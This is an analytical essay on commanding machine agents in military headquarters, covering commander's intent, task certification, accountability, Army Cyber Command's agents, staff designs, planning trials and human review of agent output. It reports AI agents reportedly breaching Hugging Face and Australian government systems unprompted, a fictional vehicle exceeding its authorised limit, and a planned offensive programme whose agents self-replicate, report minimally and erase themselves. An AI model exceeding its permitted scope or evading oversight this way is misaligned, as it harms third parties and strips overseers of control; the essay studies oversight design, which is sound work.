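An instruction covers the circumstances a commander foresaw, and her intent has to cover the rest. For example, she may order a unit to deny the enemy a bridge by 06:00 when she needs the same bridge for her own supplies at noon. A subordinate who knows only the instruction may blow up the bridge, whereas one who understands her intent will leave it intact and put guns on the approaches.

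Commanders can catch this kind of misunderstanding before it does damage. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Army Research Laboratory, describe two ways to do so in a paper on partnerships between soldiers and machines. In a confirmation brief, subordinates restate the mission and intent in their own words. In a back brief, they explain in detail how they will do the job, including routes, timings, risks and what else they need.

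Both briefs would be easy to run with an agent, but the confirmation brief would reveal less than it does with a captain. Language models are very good at rewording text, so a fluent restatement of the intent is weak evidence that the agent will act on it. The back brief is a better test, since a plan that includes explosives would reveal the misunderstanding. But it covers only what the agent expects to happen. To learn how an agent handles surprises, a unit would have to run it through many simulated missions in which following the order would no longer serve its purpose, and count how often the agent served the purpose.

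In Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*, William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at RAND, says that people trust a 19-year-old Marine corporal with live ammunition partly because the corporal knows enough about the world to think, "Yeah, I probably shouldn't do that." He says publicly available AI lacks this knowledge. This is an expert's opinion rather than a measurement, but recent events lend it some support. According to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), AI agents have in recent months breached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and broken into Australian government computers, although nobody had told them to attack anything.

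The agents in those incidents had goals and were free to choose how to pursue them, and they went outside the limits their operators had assumed. A student told to pass an exam knows not to break into the examiner's office, even if nobody says so. Commanders leave hundreds of such limits unstated, and mission command depends on their being able to do so.

The same behaviour can look like initiative when it turns out well. Hepworth and colleagues tell a fictional story about a driverless vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to surgery.

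1. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks a partly covered track and tells it to put concealment before speed.
2. She adds that if a change of route would lengthen the journey by more than 5 per cent, it should notify her with a recommendation.
3. Dust makes the vehicle easier to spot, so it slows down. This adds 2 to 3 per cent, which is within its authority.
4. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, but the message doesn't get through.
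5. It takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about it partway through and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as disciplined initiative, and a human driver would probably have deserved praise for it. A safety engineer reading the vehicle's log would see a system that exceeded its limit without approval. The correct view depends on why the commander set the limit at 5 per cent, which she never told the vehicle. If she only wanted to avoid wasting time, the detour served her purpose. But if the surgeons were about to move, or she knew of a minefield beyond the track, the detour could have killed the soldier.

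Hepworth and colleagues use the story to revise an earlier assessment by Robert Bunker. In a 2020 paper for the Association of the United States Army (AUSA), Bunker argued that mission command was written only with humans in mind. The table compares the two assessments of whether each principle can apply to machines.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues | Reason for the later verdict |
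|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | A commander can have confidence in the vehicle, but it can't trust her |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" | The vehicle has a working model of the mission and its limits |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | Intent supplies its goals and bounds |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | Orders set an end state without a method |
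| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within bounds | The vehicle got round the tree |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | The vehicle can calculate and compare risks |

Four of the six verdicts became more favourable, and the evidence for the change is a story whose writers decided what the vehicle understood. The story shows what commanding a machine by intent might look like, but not that a machine would behave that way. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap, writing that researchers have measured shared understanding only on the human side and that nobody has defined it for the machine.

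The verdict both assessments reach on risk acceptance seems wrong. A vehicle can estimate that a route carries a one in ten chance of ambush, but accepting that risk means deciding that the route is worth risking the soldier's life and living with the result, and in the story the commander does both.

### Whether trust carries over to the next task

A commander who has seen a lieutenant run a good night patrol will trust him with a daylight one, and probably with a convoy. The inference is usually safe because human abilities tend to be correlated, and people who can do a hard task can nearly always do easier related ones.

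The abilities of machine agents are much less even. The War on the Rocks essay draws on results from METR, a nonprofit that times people on tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. In 2023 the best models had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human expert about four minutes, and that task length has since passed 16 hours. But Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

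The essay concludes that averages are useless for judging a subordinate and that commanders should certify agents task by task, as the Army certifies soldiers. This is sensible, but it takes a lot of testing. Six successes in six tests are weak evidence, because an agent that fails almost four times in ten would still pass all six about 5 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time, a unit would need 59 successes in a row. Nobody tests a lieutenant 59 times, because commanders can already infer so much about him from his training and other work.

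A headquarters could know more about an agent's performance on a given task than it will ever know about a captain's, because a unit can run the agent through a thousand simulated missions over a weekend and every copy starts with the same abilities. But the copies also share the same faults, so a trick that fools one may fool them all at the same time.

Certification by task doesn't fit easily with mission command, which exists for situations nobody planned. Restricting an agent to tasks it has passed a test on amounts to giving it a list of permitted tasks. But if it may improvise, it will be doing something nobody has tested, and its record on other tasks is a poor guide to how well it will do. The essay recommends both certification and freedom to act when cut off, without explaining how an agent should recognise that it is no longer doing a task it was certified for.

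Madison and colleagues consider trust between people and AI more fragile than trust among people, and they warn that people find it hard to keep an accurate picture of a system whose behaviour changes as it learns. After retraining, an agent may be better at the task it got wrong and worse at something it used to do well. A similar problem arises with people when their equipment changes. Stanton, a commander quoted by the DefenseScoop reporter Lawrence, says the military has to build a qualification system for this. Cyber operators would go to the range whenever the military deployed something new, so that he could be confident before giving orders. An agent that has changed since its last test would need to requalify at least as thoroughly.

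### Subordinates who can't answer

A person put in a post becomes answerable for what happens there. The War on the Rocks essay concedes that an agent does not, and that human commanders must therefore own every authority and every risk. Hepworth and colleagues agree that people remain accountable, and would place that accountability in the unit as a whole, with its established rules and chain of command.

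This settles who answers to an inquiry. But being answerable also restrains people before they act. A captain acting alone knows he may have to explain why he fired, and this restrains him. He can also refuse an unlawful order and say why. An agent may have rules that make it stop in some cases, but the threat of a court martial can't influence it, so the limits on its tools and permissions have to restrain it instead.

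A national security memorandum of June 2026 ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, so that such systems "respect the chain of command". The essay takes this wording as a sign that machine agents have discretion. It argues that only something able to break a rule can respect one, and that agents must therefore be subordinates. The drafters may simply have meant that a weapon should take orders only from authorised people, as a locked safe opens only for those with the key.

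A colonel with four company commanders shares accountability with four people, each of whom has his own reasons to be careful. If she delegates the same amount of work to forty machine agents, she alone is accountable for it. She can give orders to all forty in a minute, but the number she can responsibly command depends on how many she can inspect.

### Army Cyber Command's agents

Army Cyber Command has gone further than any other organisation described here in treating agents as recruits. Its Task Force Lexington, about ten people under a lieutenant colonel, builds and trains them. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) reports the training sequence Lieutenant General Eubank described in the summer. Each agent gets a work role from the human cyber force, such as host analyst, and that role's job qualification record. It trains to the standard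 the command sets for people, then goes on a mission with a human watching. If it makes a mistake, staff show it the right way and retrain it.

By then the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" searching the military network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026). It had avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their cost. In October, Military Times reporter Ceder wrote that every machine team checks in with a human team daily. For each routine task, a governance board decides whether an agent can work unsupervised or still needs a person to approve its work. Eubank said that for now a human remains in the loop for all of it.

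This is a cautious version of the subordinate argument. New agents, like new soldiers, start with little authority and get more one task at a time. Eubank told an audience that his staff ask every day whether a risk is one "that a human should be answering" or one that an agent can answer. So far, he said, no agent has assumed risk on its own behalf. He seems to use "risk" to mean both making a risky decision and being accountable for the result. The board could let an agent decide whether to cut off a suspicious server, but no board can hold the agent accountable for what happens to the hospital whose records were on it.

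All the results are the command's own claims. Eubank says that an agent finished in two days what takes an analytics support officer six months, and that none of the agents "have strayed to this point", as The Vanguard USA reports. He has published no error rates, and it is unclear from these accounts what the six-month job was or whether the agent did it correctly. At that speed, an agent produces about three months of an officer's work between daily checks, so the human team can't be redoing all of it. They must be sampling, and how often an agent strays unnoticed would depend on how they choose the sample.

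The same command is looking for agents that nobody could check daily. Help Net Security, citing documents obtained by The Intercept, describes a programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, mainly for offensive missions. Its agents would infiltrate an enemy network, find targets, copy themselves to other devices and disable or delete what they find there. Operators could set what triggers an attack and where it happens. The agents would then report back as little as possible, work with "minimal human oversight" and erase themselves when they finish. It isn't known whether a working version exists, and the command did not answer The Intercept's questions about preventing unintended damage.

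ECHOTRIBBLE is the hardest form of the essay's test of acting while cut off. Its agents couldn't give a back brief when circumstances changed, and they would destroy much of the evidence for a review by erasing themselves. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, asked what would happen if the route to the target ran through an American water utility. A corporal would probably stop without being ordered to. With an agent, someone must have thought of water utilities in advance or have good evidence that it would stop anyway.

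Task Force Lexington's methods could help with part of this, since years of supervised work would show which agents stay within their limits. But those agents work on the Army's own network, where people watch them. Their record there might not predict how they behave on an enemy's network, where defenders try to deceive them and no one will correct them.

### Calling it a teammate

Eubank talks about watching agents "learn and grow". Hepworth and colleagues would give robots the equivalent of a rank, to mark their suitability for a mission and their place in the flow of information. They say the rank is not meant to make robots seem human, but soldiers may take it that way. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a software quirk, until the platoon decides the vehicle has a favourite human and treats it like a working dog. That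 would be harmless unless someone risked his life to recover the vehicle, or took its apparent attachment as a sign that it was reliable.

Some experiments have tested whether labels change behaviour, but none of them compared "tool" with "subordinate" for the same machine. The West Point aircraft experiment came close. It presented every adviser as a team member and varied whether that member was described as an algorithm or a human analyst. This description made little difference to how readily the cadets switched to the adviser's answer, but they switched more often when told it had been extensively tested.

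Rank might matter more than the word "teammate". *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, cited earlier for its summary of the drone-pilot dilemma, reports an experiment whose main finding is the title. If this holds in a headquarters, calling an agent a subordinate would make staff more willing to follow it and less likely to blame it. That would help if the agent was accurate but do harm if it wasn't, since the label doesn't indicate accuracy.

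Who gives the orders also seems to matter. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed the machines than in teams where machines directed the humans. The study compared two arrangements of authority, so it can't show how cadets would react to different names for the same arrangement. It does suggest that "subordinate" would be more welcome than "commander", and perhaps more welcome than "teammate", which doesn't specify who is in charge.

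Giving a machine a rank also encourages people to assume it has abilities that no one has tested. A medic who hears a vehicle called "corporal" assumes it can do everything corporals can normally do. She would be better served by a plate on the vehicle's side stating that it is cleared to carry casualties alone on tracks, has not been tested in deep mud, and was last retrained on Tuesday.

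## Designing a headquarters around people and machine agents

Even when an agent is certified for particular tasks, who checks its work and who can stop it depend on how the headquarters divides up decisions. The main proposals for redesigning headquarters divide them differently.

Their supporters largely agree that today's headquarters are hard to coordinate and vulnerable to attack. An American joint staff has nine numbered sections, from personnel to civil affairs. Nine sections form 36 pairs that may have to reconcile their work, and a tenth would add nine more. Large headquarters are also easy to find and hit. In an essay carried by FlaglerLive, Benjamin Jensen, a scholar of military strategy and Army reserve officer, cites Russia's "Graveyard of Command Posts" in Ukraine. If software did some of the staff's work, commanders could keep fewer people in one place.

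### Who decides what

*Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes three small staffs built around agents. In the Networked Staff, each section keeps a few people and gets its own agent. The intelligence agent sends its estimate of the enemy's options directly to the fires agent, which works out what to shoot at and whether there is enough ammunition. In the Relational Staff, several clusters of agents each plan the whole operation within seconds. A commander could ask one cluster for a defence and another for a spoiling attack, then compare the plans. In the Adaptive Staff, a small team works through a planning agent, and other agents keep adjusting its plans as supplies, readiness and the enemy change.

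The War on the Rocks article on the Nellis trial proposes narrower staff cuts. A headquarters would remove people who mainly produce information, such as those who collect data and assemble briefings. It would keep those who coordinate the sections, challenge the analysis and take responsibility for the result.

During an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division kept all its existing staff and gave them software as an aid, as three of its captains describe in an article for the Modern War Institute.

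| Design | What the software does | What the staff decide | What the commander decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networked Staff | Passes estimates between sections and drafts plans | Whether the agents' conclusions are sound | Which plan to adopt |
| Relational Staff | Produces complete, competing plans | Very little, since few staff remain | What to ask each cluster, and whose plan to adopt |
| Adaptive Staff | Revises plans continuously | What the planning agent should work on | Which option to adopt from a changing menu |
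| Smaller information staff | Gathers data, updates estimates and drafts some options | Whether the analysis holds up, and how the sections' work fits together | What to do and how much risk to accept |
| Existing staff with aids | Extracts tasks from orders and drafts documents | Whether each product is correct, and (with the commander) what the options are | Intent, main effort, fires and risk |

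The most important difference is who writes the options. Agents write them in all three CSIS designs. At Fort Polk, the plans officer, the operations officer and the commander worked them out by hand at a map. In either case, a commander who picks one of three plans formally has the right to decide, but whoever wrote those plans has already ruled out the other options.

Jensen and Strohmeyer describe how they expect their designs to fail. The Networked Staff depends on the links between its agents, which an enemy would try to jam, and human review could slow it down. The Relational Staff depends on the one person who makes the decisions. If she lacks the experience to ask good questions, nobody else is there to ask them. An enemy would also have strong reasons to kill, blackmail or deceive her.

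Jensen and Strohmeyer prefer the Adaptive Staff, but their test of it was weak. They loaded more than 200 texts on military doctrine, staff history and social theory into Scale AI's Donovan platform. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude how each design would perform against a Chinese blockade, missile strike and landing, and the Adaptive Staff came out best in all three models' answers. Officers with at least ten years' service discussed the answers in three workshops of about ten people each. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative", yet one of their key findings is that smaller staffs "consistently" produced more viable options faster than large ones. That finding is based on the models' descriptions of what such staffs might do, as no actual staff of either size took part.

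The Pentagon's AI office, which supported *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, and Strohmeyer, who directs agentic warfare and strategy at Scale AI, also had an interest in the subject, according to the affiliations on CSIS's page for the report. The designs may still be good. Jensen and Strohmeyer themselves call for several years of wargames that pit competing staffs against the same threats, with annual reports to Congress.

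The narrower cut would take longer to cause problems, but it could eventually leave the headquarters without officers who can challenge an intelligence estimate. A major can tell that an estimate is too neat because she built hundreds of them as a captain. If agents build them all, the headquarters will lose that skill at about the time today's officers leave the service. War on the Rocks also warns that a staff may lose the habit of planning without machines, and that an enemy could mislead a thin staff with decoys and false signals. It recommends trying the idea in one headquarters first.

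### What the trials found

The Nellis figures come from DASH 3, an Air Force experiment held in September 2025. Software took under a minute and 97 per cent of its plans were viable, while people took about 19 minutes and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official account, reports that six companies and one in-house team brought tools. The 97 per cent is the best tool's score, but the 48 per cent is for human planners in general. Comparing the best of seven tools with typical planners exaggerates the gap, and Henley doesn't give the other tools' scores.

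Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the project, offered further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' training, such as protecting a disabled navy ship. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants and the software were given about 20 pages of material beforehand, and under pressure people forgot or misremembered parts of it. None of the tools was ready for operational use. Producing options is also only one of the 13 steps the Air Force lists for reaching an executable plan.

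Some of these conditions are realistic. People at war are also tired, face unfamiliar problems and have too much to read, so software that can store and retrieve all of it has a real advantage. But the best tool worked from data that its maker had cleaned up beforehand, which is harder to justify because information about an enemy won't arrive in that state.

Software can produce plans faster than officers can check them. In an earlier trial in the same series, human planners wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and the software wrote ten in roughly eight seconds, but not all the machine plans would have worked, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. In one case,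 only 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, though the Air Force says a single adjustment would have raised the figure above 90. At 70 per cent, 90 of every 300 solutions would be invalid, and an officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours to check all 300.

In a wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025, a team of staff officers had trouble letting go of a language model's flawed plan. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that the team used Donovan, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which proposed a plan that looked sound but ignored limits on resources. Half an hour into play, the team realised that the plan could not work, but one member still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team lost time adjusting and nearly lost the game.

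In another exercise that month, student strategists wrote a policy response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation, so they had not simply copied it. But neither the students nor the model considered Taiwan, an omission the lead facilitator noticed. This suggests that people and a model working from the same scenario can overlook the same issue, and that someone outside the group may notice it. Wilcox and Metcalf draw a stronger conclusion, that such models can't reason about situations without precedent. One missing topic is weak evidence for that, especially since the students missed it too.

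Wilcox and Metcalf also cite earlier experiments with the staff of US Army North, in which language models could not calculate reliably, reason properly about geography or remember material beyond their context window (the amount of text they can take in at once). These are serious faults in a planner. But OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with more capable models, so the results are better evidence of how officers behave when software is wrong than of what current software can do. Wilcox and Metcalf call their wargame evidence anecdotal.

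The Fort Polk brigade gave software the least freedom and reported the best results. Twelve hours into planning, the plans officer talked through a complex defence at a map for 20 minutes while a tool transcribed him. The intelligence and fire support officers added details. Thirty minutes later, another tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of a brigade order in the Army's format. Over the exercise, the staff completed three full orders in about 23 hours each. They also sent their battalions a warning order within an hour of receiving the division's instructions.

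The drafts contained errors that could kill people. The software got unit names wrong, swapped phase lines (lines on the map that coordinate movement), and invented control measures that sounded real. Some of its travel times were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains say section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat a draft as a checked product. They can't know how many errors were missed, and they had no brigade without the tools to compare against. They also worked on unclassified networks that no one was jamming.

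The Fort Polk staff could find the errors partly because they had written the plan. A plans officer who has just described a withdrawal across two phase lines will notice when the order reverses them. Officers reading a plan that software wrote from scratch have no memory of their own plan to compare it with. This may explain why the War College team took half an hour to see the flaw in its plan, though the tasks were too different for a firm conclusion.

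### Hypotheses about delegation

None of these trials let software make a decision. In 2018, the group SAS-143 listed what it expected to happen when commanders delegate decisions to machines. The following four items are labelled "partial and preliminary" in NATO's slides, and the last is a question.

1. Giving machines decision rights doesn't change where an approach to command lies in the three-dimensional space described earlier.
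2. Delegating to machines makes a force more agile.
3. It makes a force more efficient while an operation goes to plan, and less efficient when the situation changes.
4. Will the people who work with the machines accept it?

The second and third seem to conflict, because NATO researchers use "agile" for a force that copes well with change. They could both be true if delegation helps a force to adapt but makes adapting more work. For example, an agent might find a new crossing site in seconds, but the staff might then spend hours undoing orders the agent had already sent to the trucks.

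The first claim looks doubtful. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) argues that introducing agents shifts all three dimensions at once, often without anyone deciding to shift them. An agent that chooses which sources to search has partly decided what the commander can know. When an agent coordinates other agents, it replaces conversations among staff, and the checking that happened in them is lost. The paper reasons from how agents work, without experimental evidence, but the slides give no argument for the opposite view.

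NATO C2COE's *Agile Multi-Domain C2 of Socio-Technical Organizations in Complex Endeavors* announces the final report of the SAS-143 group. The findings it describes concern harmonisation, the group's term for how armed forces and civilian organisations that don't share a commander can avoid conflicts and help each other. The group concluded that these organisations have to think beyond their traditional approaches to command. The announcement includes no result on delegating decisions to machines, so it gives no reason to treat the four items as more than questions for an experiment.

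### Three reviewers

Most designs rely on people to catch the agents' mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each catch 60 per cent of faulty recommendations, and any one of them can stop a recommendation. If they judge independently, 6.4 per cent of faulty recommendations get past all three (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If the second and third accept whatever the first accepted, 40 per cent get through, the same as with one reviewer.

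Partial deference also lets many faults through. If the second and third reviewers each defer half the time, missing every fault when they defer and 40 per cent when they don't, each misses 70 per cent of the faults that reach them. About 20 per cent of faults (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7) then get past all three reviewers.

Reviewers can also fail together without speaking to each other. Suppose each of three reviewers catches 90 per cent of easy faults and 30 per cent of hard ones, and half of the faults are easy. Each reviewer still catches 60 per cent overall. But all three miss 0.1 per cent of the easy faults and 34.3 per cent of the hard ones, so about 17 per cent of all faults get through. A report missing from the agent's data is a hard fault for anyone who reads only the agent's summary. Giving one reviewer the engineers' own map might help with that, but putting the reviewers in separate rooms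 won't.

In the CSIS test, three language models agreed on the Adaptive Staff, but they had answered the same prompts from the same collection of texts, and their makers had trained them on much of the same public writing. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

Making reviewers independent also increases the number of good recommendations they stop. If each of three independent reviewers wrongly stops 10 per cent of good recommendations, together they stop 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, ten of them faulty. The reviewers will catch about nine of the faulty ones and stop about 24 of the 90 good ones. This is tolerable if a stop means a ten-minute check, but not if it means the recommendation is rejected.

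### Judging first, and assigning a challenger

A headquarters can keep people's judgements independent of the agent's by having them write down their own answers before they see the agent's. An officer who has done this can see where the two answers differ and has to explain why. If she reads the agent's answer first, she may never form her own.

Wilcox and Metcalf recommend thinking about a problem before putting it to a model. Their wargame suggests that delay alone isn't enough. Because of earlier experiments, the organisers had discouraged the team from using Donovan at the start, but the team asked it for solutions as soon as the rules allowed and fixed on the first one. The West Point cadets committed to an answer before seeing each recommendation, and they seldom gave up a correct one. But every group in that experiment answered first, so it can't show whether answering first was the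 reason.

Making a judgment before consulting the agent takes time, and doing it in full would lose most of the software's benefit. People may also defend a poor plan because they wrote it. A quicker approach is for them to record only their preference and what would change it. Before the night shift, the division's planners could write "northern site, unless artillery moves within range". That takes a minute, and it would make the agent's 03:40 warning much harder to leave in the log, because the planners would already have agreed that such a warning matters.

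A headquarters can also assign someone to argue against the agent's recommendation. A captain who objects because it is his turn doesn't look disloyal or slow to learn the new system. In the experiment by Chiang and colleagues described earlier, civilian groups relied on advice somewhat more appropriately when a language model played this role. At Fort Polk, the brigade's executive officer had a tool generate hard questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. He took them into the meeting where the sections coordinated their work. The captains thought this was the most underappreciated use of the software, though they didn't measure its effect.

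An officer assigned to challenge plans must spend time on it, and colleagues may learn to ignore him. A machine challenger takes almost no staff time but may share the planning agent's faults, especially if both use the same model and data. In the War College exercise, a facilitator who had not been writing the students' papers noticed the missing Taiwan question. A challenger from outside the planning team, with access to at least one source the agent doesn't use, is therefore more likely to find a fault that is hard to spot.

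### Authority to stop

A challenger who finds a fault still has to get somebody to act on it. If only the colonel can halt a plan, a captain has to persuade the colonel that the colonel's own plan is wrong. A headquarters can avoid this by letting whoever is on duty checking targets or crossing sites, whatever their rank, put a recommendation on hold until a named person has reviewed it. The commander can lift the hold, but has to do so personally and give a reason.

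The Fort Polk captains came close to this by urging brigades to name a validator for each type of product before adopting the software. They think a brigade is worse off adopting the tools without such rules than not adopting them. The aviation record supports the general idea, since first officers often failed to correct captains when they had to rely on persuasion. But none of the military trials compared a staff whose junior members could stop a plan with one whose junior members could only object.

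The right to stop a machine agent is of little use to people who don't understand what it is doing. Richard and colleagues say a supervisor needs awareness, authority and time, among other things, as well as an accurate idea of what the system is doing. The human check on the Patriot batteries that shot down the F-18 failed because the people responsible lacked that understanding. Holds also cause delay, and an enemy who learned what triggers them could try to trigger them on purpose. A headquarters can limit the delay by having a hold expire after, say, 15 minutes unless the person responsible renews it. But a hold on a strike or a river crossing should probably stay in place until someone explicitly lifts it.

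### Logs and planted errors

If staff record each override and the reason for it, the headquarters can later compare the reasons with what happened and learn where the agent is weak. An approval rate can't show this because, as Richard and colleagues point out, it rises both when a system improves and when approving becomes routine. Once people approve nearly everything, the system is in effect making the decision. Richard and colleagues therefore want armed forces to measure rejections and record the reasons for them.

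*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording how often people override the system and how long they take to approve its recommendations. It treats both as the cost of human oversight. This may encourage the wrong habit, because a headquarters trying to reduce that cost will welcome quick approvals and few overrides. Approval of a twenty-page plan in four seconds suggests that nobody read it. The proposal, from a Brazilian military engineering institute, is a concept that nobody has yet built or tested.

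If reviewers examined only overrides, an officer worried about blame would see overriding as riskier than accepting, so reviewers also need a random sample of acceptances. Suppose staff accept 200 recommendations a day and a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each of ten, or two and a half hours a day. If 2 per cent of accepted recommendations are faulty, she will find about six faults in a month, enough to show that there is a problem but hardly enough to identify what kind. People will also stop writing honest reasons if the log is used in their performance reports, so the reviewer probably shouldn't be the person who writes those reports.

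Trainers can learn more quickly by planting wrong recommendations in exercises and counting how many the staff catch. Wilcox and Metcalf want officers to break models in training before using them in operations, so that they see where the models fail. The Patriot crews' rote drills had given them little chance to see such failures.

Planted errors would also show whether reviewers are independent. If three independent reviewers each catch 60 of 100 planted errors, only about six errors should get past all three. If 20 do, the reviewers are deferring to each other or looking in the same places. The trainers could find out which by having the reviewers work separately and checking whether the number falls.

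A small test of how well staff catch planted errors can mislead. If they catch 12 of 20, their measured catch rate is 60 per cent, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. A larger test would be more precise, but writing 100 believable errors takes skilled people a long time. Staff who know that trainers are planting errors will also look harder than usual. Planting errors during a real operation would be more realistic, but somebody might act on one.

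### Time to check

All of these measures take time, and staff under pressure will stop checking work before they stop producing it. Richard and colleagues cite studies of people supervising remote vehicles and other machines. The time available to intervene was consistently one of the strongest predictors of how well these people took over, and it often mattered more than experience. The tasks were mostly civilian, but the finding suggests that a headquarters can't make up for a lack of time by choosing better officers.

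Protecting that time means limiting how many recommendations reach people. Three officers who each work eight hours and spend ten minutes on a recommendation can check 144 a day. If the agent produces 1,000, the headquarters has to leave 856 unchecked, have the agent send fewer, or assign about 18 more officers. If the commander doesn't choose, the 856 go unchecked. Richard and colleagues warn that reviewers have the least time when operations move fastest, because the system sets the number of recommendations while the staff's capacity stays the same.

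At Fort Polk, software saved hours of typing and formatting, which helped make time for checking plans. The captains say the commander and staff spent the saved time thinking about the fight. A headquarters that instead used it to cut posts or shorten deadlines would produce plans faster but have no extra time to examine them.

### The cost in speed

An officer could object that the whole point of the agents was speed, and that an enemy who acts on machine recommendations in one minute will beat a headquarters that writes down its own view, hears a challenger and waits for a hold to expire. Even one reviewer may be too slow against ballistic missiles. Jensen and Strohmeyer also worry that human review in the Networked Staff could slow the flow of data that makes the design attractive.

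The usual reply is that the amount of review can depend on an action's stakes and whether it can be undone. *Agentic Warfare*, a paper by Scale AI, which sells such systems, recommends giving machines more authority over planning and logistics sooner, and requiring more human judgement for lethal or escalatory actions. Braga and colleagues would let agents compile administrative reports fairly freely but require direct human control over anything that affects a weapon. Richard and colleagues discuss software that checks high-consequence actions against written rules before carrying them out. These checks add little delay but work only for limits that can be stated exactly.

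Reviewing every recommendation in the same way makes little sense, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 5 per cent of recommendations are faulty and a check catches 60 per cent of those. The check then prevents a mistake in three cases out of 100, so it is worthwhile when a mistake would do more than about 33 times as much harm as the delay. If a wrong route would delay a supply convoy by two hours, a check that holds it up for more than about four minutes isn't worth making. The risk that a wrong target could be a school can easily justify a delay of an hour or more, unless troops are under fire from the site.

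Sorting decisions by stakes is hard because the same type of action can be trivial or disastrous. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes two reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before it begins. A rule that grades actions by type would treat the two alike, and so would a test that used one to represent both. Someone who knows the plan has to identify which units matter at the time, and the agent shouldn't rate the stakes of its own proposals.

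Reversible steps can also add up to something irreversible. Suppose the agent changes the division's preferred crossing from the northern site to the southern one, then reorders the fuel deliveries. Both changes are easy to undo. But at 22:00 the bridging trucks start south on the only road that can carry them, which commits the division to the southern site even if no one above the rank of captain has looked at the choice. If the headquarters wants a person to make that decision, it has to identify the trucks' departure in advance as the step that needs approval, and give that person time to check the minefield map before then.
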